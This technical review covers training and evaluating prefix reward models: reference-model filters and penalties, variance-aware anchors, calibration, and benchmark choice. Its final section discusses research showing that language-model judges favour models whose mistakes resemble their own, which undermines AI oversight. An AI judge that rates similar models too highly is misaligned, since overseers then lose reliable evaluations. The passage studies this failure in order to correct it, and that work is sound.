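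ANCHOR's penalty also keeps the representation of every prefix close to the frozen model's, because in a model that reads from left to right, the hidden state at each token represents the prefix up to that point. This doesn't make prefix scores accurate, because the preference loss still applies only to full responses. Training on prefix pairs with this penalty might limit the damage from noisy inherited labels without a filter, but Le and colleagues didn't test this.

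### Anchors for the level and spread of scores

In Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, also from May 2026, an anchor is a label and not a frozen network. The method is for responses on which people disagree. Its reward model gives each response a mean score $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, which is meant to reflect how much opinions vary. The predicted share of people who prefer $y^1$ is

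$$\Phi\left(\frac{r(x,y^1) - r(x,y^2)}{\sqrt{s(x,y^1)^2 + s(x,y^2)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all of these predictions unchanged, and so does adding a constant to every mean. Comparisons alone therefore can't determine the values.

Fang and colleagues resolve this by labelling each response by whether its quality reaches a low threshold $\tau_1$ and whether it reaches a higher threshold $\tau_2$, which sorts responses into bad, normal and good. The model's probability that a response reaches threshold $\tau_k$ is $\Phi((r-\tau_k)/s)$, so the two thresholds give two equations for the two unknowns, $r$ and $s$. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of reaching the low one and a 50% chance of reaching the high one. These probabilities correspond to 1 and 0 standard deviations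 on the normal distribution, so $(r+1)/s = 1$ and $(r-1)/s = 0$. The only solution is $r = 1$ and $s = 2$.

The training loss is the loss on the comparisons plus 0.1 times the loss on these labels. The label loss works like a coarse version of $D_{\text{score}}$, because it pulls each score towards one of three ranges instead of an exact value.

Existing preference datasets rarely have such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them with a model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series or with one of two DeepSeek language models acting as judges. They scored all the responses and put the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for Llama students of three sizes, where "no anchors" means the same kind of model trained on comparisons alone:

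| Student and dataset | No anchors | Skywork | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MultiPref | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| 1B, HelpSteer2 | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| 1B, HelpSteer3 | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| 1B, PersonalLLM | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |
| 3B, MultiPref | 73.2% | 82.1% | 78.4% | 80.4% |
| 3B, HelpSteer3 | 78.7% | 82.7% | 79.9% | 83.8% |
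| 8B, MultiPref | 78.3% | 82.9% | 80.7% | 83.1% |
| 8B, HelpSteer2 | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 87.6% |
| Accuracy of the anchor source itself | – | 93.1% | 86.1% | 81.7% |

Skywork's labels gave the best or joint best student in five of the eight rows. But a more accurate source didn't always give a better student. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the least accurate of the three, yet its labels gave a better student than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's in five rows. Accuracy on pairs may be a poor guide to how well a model sorts single responses into three classes. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, anchors never raised accuracy by more than 2.7 points in these settings, and with the 3B student on MultiPref, Skywork's labels lowered it.

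The theory probably doesn't explain the gains in accuracy. Doubling or shifting all the scores doesn't change any rankings, so removing that ambiguity shouldn't by itself improve them. A simpler explanation is that the labels carry information from a stronger model. Fang and colleagues could have tested this by training an ordinary reward model with no standard deviation on the same labels, but they don't report doing so.

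The proof also assumes that the threshold labels reflect the same variation in opinion as the comparisons. Labels that come from one model's scores contain no human disagreement, so the standard deviation learned from them may partly measure how hard that model's labels are to predict.

In a simulation with known true values, the model recovered both the means and the standard deviations, which supports the theory. It still did better than a model without anchors when up to 40% of the anchor labels were changed at random. But random errors partly cancel out, whereas a reference that consistently underrates hesitant openings would pull all their scores down.

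### A pair on which the reference is wrong

The grape example shows how a penalty and a filter treat such an error. The label favours "Probably not, one grape sounds harmless", but the reference has a gap of −1 against it. If the student trains on this pair with a gap penalty, its loss for a gap of $g$ is

$$-\log\sigma(g) + \lambda\,(g+1)^2$$

The label pushes $g$ upwards and the penalty pulls it towards −1. If the student can set this gap freely, it ends up here:

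| Strength of the penalty $\lambda$ | Student's gap | Predicted chance that the better response wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | grows without limit | approaches 100% |
| 0.01 | 2.57 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 66% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −0.67 | 34% |
| 10 | −0.96 | 28% |

If the reference ranks a pair wrongly with a gap of $-\Delta$, the student adopts the wrong ranking once the penalty weight $\lambda$ exceeds $1/(4\Delta)$. A weaker penalty only makes the student less confident. The threshold is 0.25 for a gap of −1 and about 0.083 for a gap of −3, so the student adopts more confident mistakes at lower penalty weights. Like SP-PRM's entropy weight, a gap penalty therefore depends on how well calibrated the reference is.

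SP-PRM's filter discards the pair, so the student learns neither the reference's mistake nor the correct order from it. The student's scores for the two openings then depend on its starting point and on the other pairs. A penalty keeps all of those other pairs, while the filter keeps only some.

When the label is wrong and the reference is right, a strong penalty gives the student the correct order, whereas the filter only removes a bad example. So a penalty is a better choice if the reference is usually right when it disagrees with the labels. If the label and the reference share an error, neither method corrects it.

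The filter looks less cautious when the same two openings occur in many pairs. If the first opening leads to the better response in 60% of them but the reference has a gap of −1 against it, the filter leaves only the 40% whose labels favour the wrong opening. With a penalty, the student trains on all the labels. At $\lambda = 0.01$ it settles at a gap of 0.30 in favour of the first opening, compared with 0.41 without a penalty. It favours the wrong opening only when $\lambda$ is above 0.05. Even an extremely strong penalty would only make the student copy the reference's gap of −1, while the filter can make the student's gap even more negative.

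## How to test for consistency and human agreement together

Xie and colleagues didn't separate the effect of SP-PRM's filter from that of its weights, or measure how often their trained students agree with people about unfinished text. A fairly modest experiment could do both, but it would need more students, stricter controls and some human judgements of unfinished text.

### The students to compare

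Suppose engineers cut 100,000 prefix pairs from a preference dataset, and the reference reward model contradicts 40,000 of the inherited labels. Every student starts from the same outcome reward model and trains with the same settings:

| Student | Training pairs | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | – |
| All pairs | All 100,000 | Equal |
| Random removal | 60,000 chosen at random | Equal |
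| Filter only | The 60,000 that pass the filter | Equal |
| Weight only | The same 60,000 as for random removal | From the reference |
| Filter and weight | The 60,000 that pass the filter | From the reference |

The last four students train on equal amounts of data, so comparing them separates the filter's effect from the weights' effect. If random removal alone beats training on all pairs, part of the benefit doesn't require a reference.

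The weight-only student needs a different formula. SP-PRM's weight doesn't depend on the sign of the reference's reward gap, so without the filter it would be large even for labels that the reference's scores strongly contradict. Using $\sigma(\Delta)$ avoids this, because it is the reference's probability that the label is right. The weight is then 0.95 for a gap of +3 and 0.12 for a gap of −2. For a fair comparison, engineers would also have to train a filter-and-weight student with this formula.

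Each student needs at least three training runs with the data in different random orders, because otherwise one lucky run could decide every comparison. The test prompts must be new to both the reference and the students. Running every test on the reference is also useful, because it requires no training and shows whether the student is more than a smaller copy of the reference.

### Agreement with labels and with people

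To test the students on prefixes, engineers can cut held-out pairs of responses after 5, 20 and 50 tokens, exclude pairs with identical openings, and report how many they excluded. At each length, they measure how often a student's ranking of the prefixes matches the inherited label, and how often it matches the student's own ranking of the full responses. The second rate is closer to the definition of score consistency.

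People then compare the same prefixes, in random order, and say which is better as it stands and which will probably lead to the better response. In the grape example, a careful reader might answer these two questions differently. Both questions need a "no preference" option because many short prefixes are equally good.

These ties are useful data. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Similarly, a student's score gaps should be smaller between prefixes that people consider equal than between prefixes where they clearly prefer one.

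For the remaining pairs, a lower rate of agreement with people can have two causes. Let $c$ be the share of pairs on which the label and people agree, and $m$ the share on which the student matches both. Whenever the label and people disagree, the student has to match exactly one of them, so

$$\text{label agreement} + \text{human agreement} = 2m + (1-c)$$

If $c$ is 60%, the two rates can't add up to more than 160%. The table shows three invented students tested on 1,000 such pairs:

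| Student | Right on the 600 pairs where label and people agree | Sides with people on the other 400 | Label agreement | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 420 | 220 | 60% | 64% |
| A | 450 | 140 | 71% | 59% |
| B | 390 | 200 | 59% | 59% |

Students A and B agree with people equally often, but only B shows the kind of damage that Xie and colleagues warn about, because it got worse even on pairs where the label and people agree. A improved on those pairs and lost human agreement only by following the label where the two conflict, which may be what a search needs.

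For the reference to succeed, the filter-and-weight student should match the labels more often than the original does, and do better than the random-removal student on pairs where the label and people agree. If two students rank 20% of 1,000 pairs differently, the difference between their agreement rates has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a difference below about 3 points could be due to chance. With 1,000 pairs at each of three lengths, three raters per pair and two questions, the test takes 18,000 short judgements.

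### Replacing one ending with many

An inherited label reflects only one ending for each prefix. A better way to measure where a prefix leads is to have the language model write 16 continuations of each prefix, match each continuation of one with a random continuation of the other, and count how often the first prefix's continuation wins. This win rate has a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points, which is large for a single pair of prefixes but averages out over many.

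*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, from May 2026, builds this uncertainty into training. Its model, BetaPRM, learns from counts of how many of 16 sampled continuations reach the right answer to a mathematics problem. Instead of one probability of success for each prefix, it predicts a distribution with mean $\mu$ and concentration $\kappa$. The standard deviation is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

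A prefix with $\mu = 0.75$ and $\kappa = 3$ has a standard deviation of 0.22, while one with the same mean and $\kappa = 99$ has a standard deviation of 0.04. Training increases the probability that the model assigns to the observed count and penalises high concentration when the mean is far from the observed success rate.

When selecting one of 16 solutions, BetaPRM was on average 1.3 to 3.4 points more accurate than an ordinary process reward model, depending on the underlying language model. Its ability to find wrong steps hardly changed.

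Another experiment is more relevant to SP-PRM, whose weights use the reward gap as a measure of confidence. The researchers used uncertainty to decide when to stop generating solutions and which unfinished ones to continue. Accuracy was about 2 points higher with BetaPRM's learned uncertainty than with an ordinary model whose uncertainty came from its score alone, usually with fewer tokens. The two models were also trained with different losses, so the uncertainty estimate may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the result suggests that a score alone doesn't fully indicate how reliable it is.

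These experiments used math problems with images, where a program can check the answer. For dialogue, the counts would have to come from human raters, for example 7 out of 10 preferring one opening.

### Checking the reference's confidence

SP-PRM's weights make sense only if the reference model's confidence on prefixes is about right. To check this, engineers can have people judge a held-out set of prefix pairs, group the pairs by the model's confidence $\sigma(|\Delta|)$, and compare the average confidence in each group with how often people agree with the model's ranking. Individual votes work better than majority verdicts because the model predicts what one person would choose. A vote of "no preference" can count as half agreement.

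The table gives an invented example with 1,000 judgements, each of a different pair:

| Stated confidence | Judgements | Observed accuracy | Confidence after scaling | SP-PRM weight before scaling | SP-PRM weight after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 300 | 52% | 52% | 1.45 | 1.44 |
| 70% | 300 | 60% | 57% | 1.64 | 1.46 |
| 88% | 250 | 68% | 66% | 2.73 | 1.56 |
| 98% | 150 | 76% | 79% | 10.20 | 1.92 |

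Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\big|$$

The error in this example is 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.15 × 22 = 12.2 percentage points. Temperature scaling reduces the error by dividing every reward gap by the same number $T$, chosen to make the observed judgements as probable as possible. Here $T$ is about 3, and the error falls to 1.9 points. The filter still keeps the same pairs, but the largest weight in the table falls from 7 times the smallest to 1.3 times.

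In a real test, engineers would fit $T$ on half of the judgements and measure the error on the other half. They would also check each prefix length separately, because with a single $T$, overconfidence on short prefixes and underconfidence on long ones could cancel out in the overall results. Small samples also inflate the measured error. With groups of this size, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 2 points, so the remaining 1.9 points could be noise.

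### The text that a search selects

The last measurement is the quality of the text that each student selects, which should be tested with both chunk search and best-of-N. A student that improves the results of both equally probably scores responses better in general, while a larger gain with chunk search is evidence of better prefix scores. People should compare the selected responses without knowing which student chose them, and the results should include the responses' average lengths.

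Accuracy on held-out pairs of full responses can't replace this test, because it gives every pair equal weight, while search uses only the top of the ranking. If a reward model ranks 100 candidates perfectly except that it puts the worst one first, it orders 4,851 of the 4,950 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 98%, but best-of-100 returns the worst response.

Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as the ranking of responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which measures how much a reward model's scores differ across the responses a language model is likely to write to a prompt. If all the scores are nearly the same, the language model gets almost no signal about which responses to make more likely. Razin and colleagues prove that the minimum training time for a given improvement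 is proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the minimum ten times longer, even if every ranking is correct.

In their experiments, an existing reward model stood in for true human preferences. They compressed its scores without changing the order, which produced a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. A language model trained with it improved more slowly than those trained with less accurate reward models. After one pass over the data, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which was deliberately built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so the negative correlation isn't a general rule.

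Best-of-N doesn't have this problem. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. The size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter in best-of-N or in other search methods that only compare scores, but it does in ARGS.

Razin and colleagues also tested RM-Gemma-2B, the model that SP-PRM's dialogue student starts from. It had the highest reward variance with every language model they trained, and the scores it gave rose the most during training. But its rankings were inaccurate, and the rise in its scores didn't bring a higher true reward. A student's average score for the text it selects is therefore not evidence of success. The best reward model also depended on the language model, so the search test should use at least two language models.

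### What existing benchmarks can add

Public benchmarks can show whether prefix training made a student worse at judging complete responses, but they can't test score consistency because they contain only complete responses.

The original RewardBench is a poor choice for this. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 didn't reliably improve results on seven newer benchmarks. For example, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma-based model scored 95.0 on RewardBench and averaged 67.0 on six other tests, while their own 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 85.2 and averaged 68.6. They also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench had the same base model or very similar training data.

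RewardBench 2 is a better test of whether a student can still choose well among complete responses. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing would score about 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses on seven other tests, and each model's average result on those tests was compared with its RewardBench 2 score, giving a correlation of 0.87.

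That correlation covers models of very different quality, so it doesn't show that a difference of a point or two matters. Students that all start from the same model may differ by only that much. Scores are less closely linked to results in reinforcement learning, where reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. Results dropped sharply, however, when the reward model and the language model came from different lineages.

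Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) is the best match for testing agreement with human preferences. Frick, Li and colleagues built it from 16,038 human choices between chatbot responses, plus 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each that a program marked right or wrong. They used nine reward models to select training data for copies of a Llama model, then collected 12,190 human votes on the results. Accuracy on the human choices predicted these votes better than the other measures did. A reward model's score in its weakest categories was a better predictor than its average score, with a correlation of up to 0.80, so it makes sense to report a student's score in its worst category too. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the paper that accompanies PPE, also reports that top models' RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results of training with them.

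These correlations are uncertain because they come from only nine reward models. A student could also gain accuracy on PPE by learning to prefer long responses. On PPE's difficult prompts, a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably just prefers longer answers, matched 59.8% of the human choices, slightly more than the 59.3% for a reward model with 340 billion parameters.

*RM-Bench* (2024) can reveal such a shift. It has roughly 1,330 prompts, and *AdaJudge* (2026) describes how each comes with three good and three bad responses, written in a concise style, a detailed plain style and a detailed style with formatting. Comparing every good response with every bad one gives nine pairs. In the hard pairs, the good response has a simpler style than the bad one, and in the easy pairs it has a more elaborate style. In 2024, even leading models struggled to beat random guessing when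 style favoured the wrong answer. If a student learns the reference's preference for lists and bold text, it should do better on the easy pairs and worse on the hard ones. The average could stay the same, so the results should include the easy, normal and hard scores.

### When the judge shares the reference's errors

Xie and colleagues used a language model in place of human raters. Such a judge may make the same mistakes as the reference, and it would then overrate a student that has copied them.

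*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of favouritism among language models. Nine models judged, without an answer key, whether 39 models' free-text answers to difficult questions were right. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. After controlling for accuracy, each judge's correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model's answers to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model's 67%, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% right, against 41%).

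For choices between two prefixes, engineers can measure this overlap with a statistic called error consistency, which the metric developed by Goel and colleagues generalises:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pairs on which the judge and the reference are both right or both wrong according to human preferences, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Suppose the reference is right on 70% of pairs and the judge on 80%. Then $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 81%, $k$ is 0.5.

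Two students that are each right on 70% of the pairs can agree with the judge at different rates. If one has copied the reference exactly, the judge agrees with it 81% of the time. If the other makes errors unrelated to the judge's, the judge agrees with it only 62% of the time. The first student then scores 19 points higher, even though the two are equally accurate.

A more capable judge may not solve this, because Goel and colleagues also found that the more accurate of 130 language models made more similar mistakes. Their evidence is correlational and comes from language models answering questions with known answers, not from reward models. It shows that the risk is plausible but doesn't show how large it would be for SP-PRM.

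Human ratings on a smaller sample of prompts can correct an AI judge's result. Suppose the judge prefers the filter-and-weight student's text on 60% of several thousand prompts, and people also rate a random 500 of them. If the judge prefers the student's text on 61% of those 500 and people prefer it on 55%, the judge overstates the student's win rate by 6 points, and the corrected figure is 54%. But if people and the judge disagree on 30% of the shared prompts, the correction alone has a standard error of 2.4 points, so 500 prompts are too few to show whether the student's text is better.
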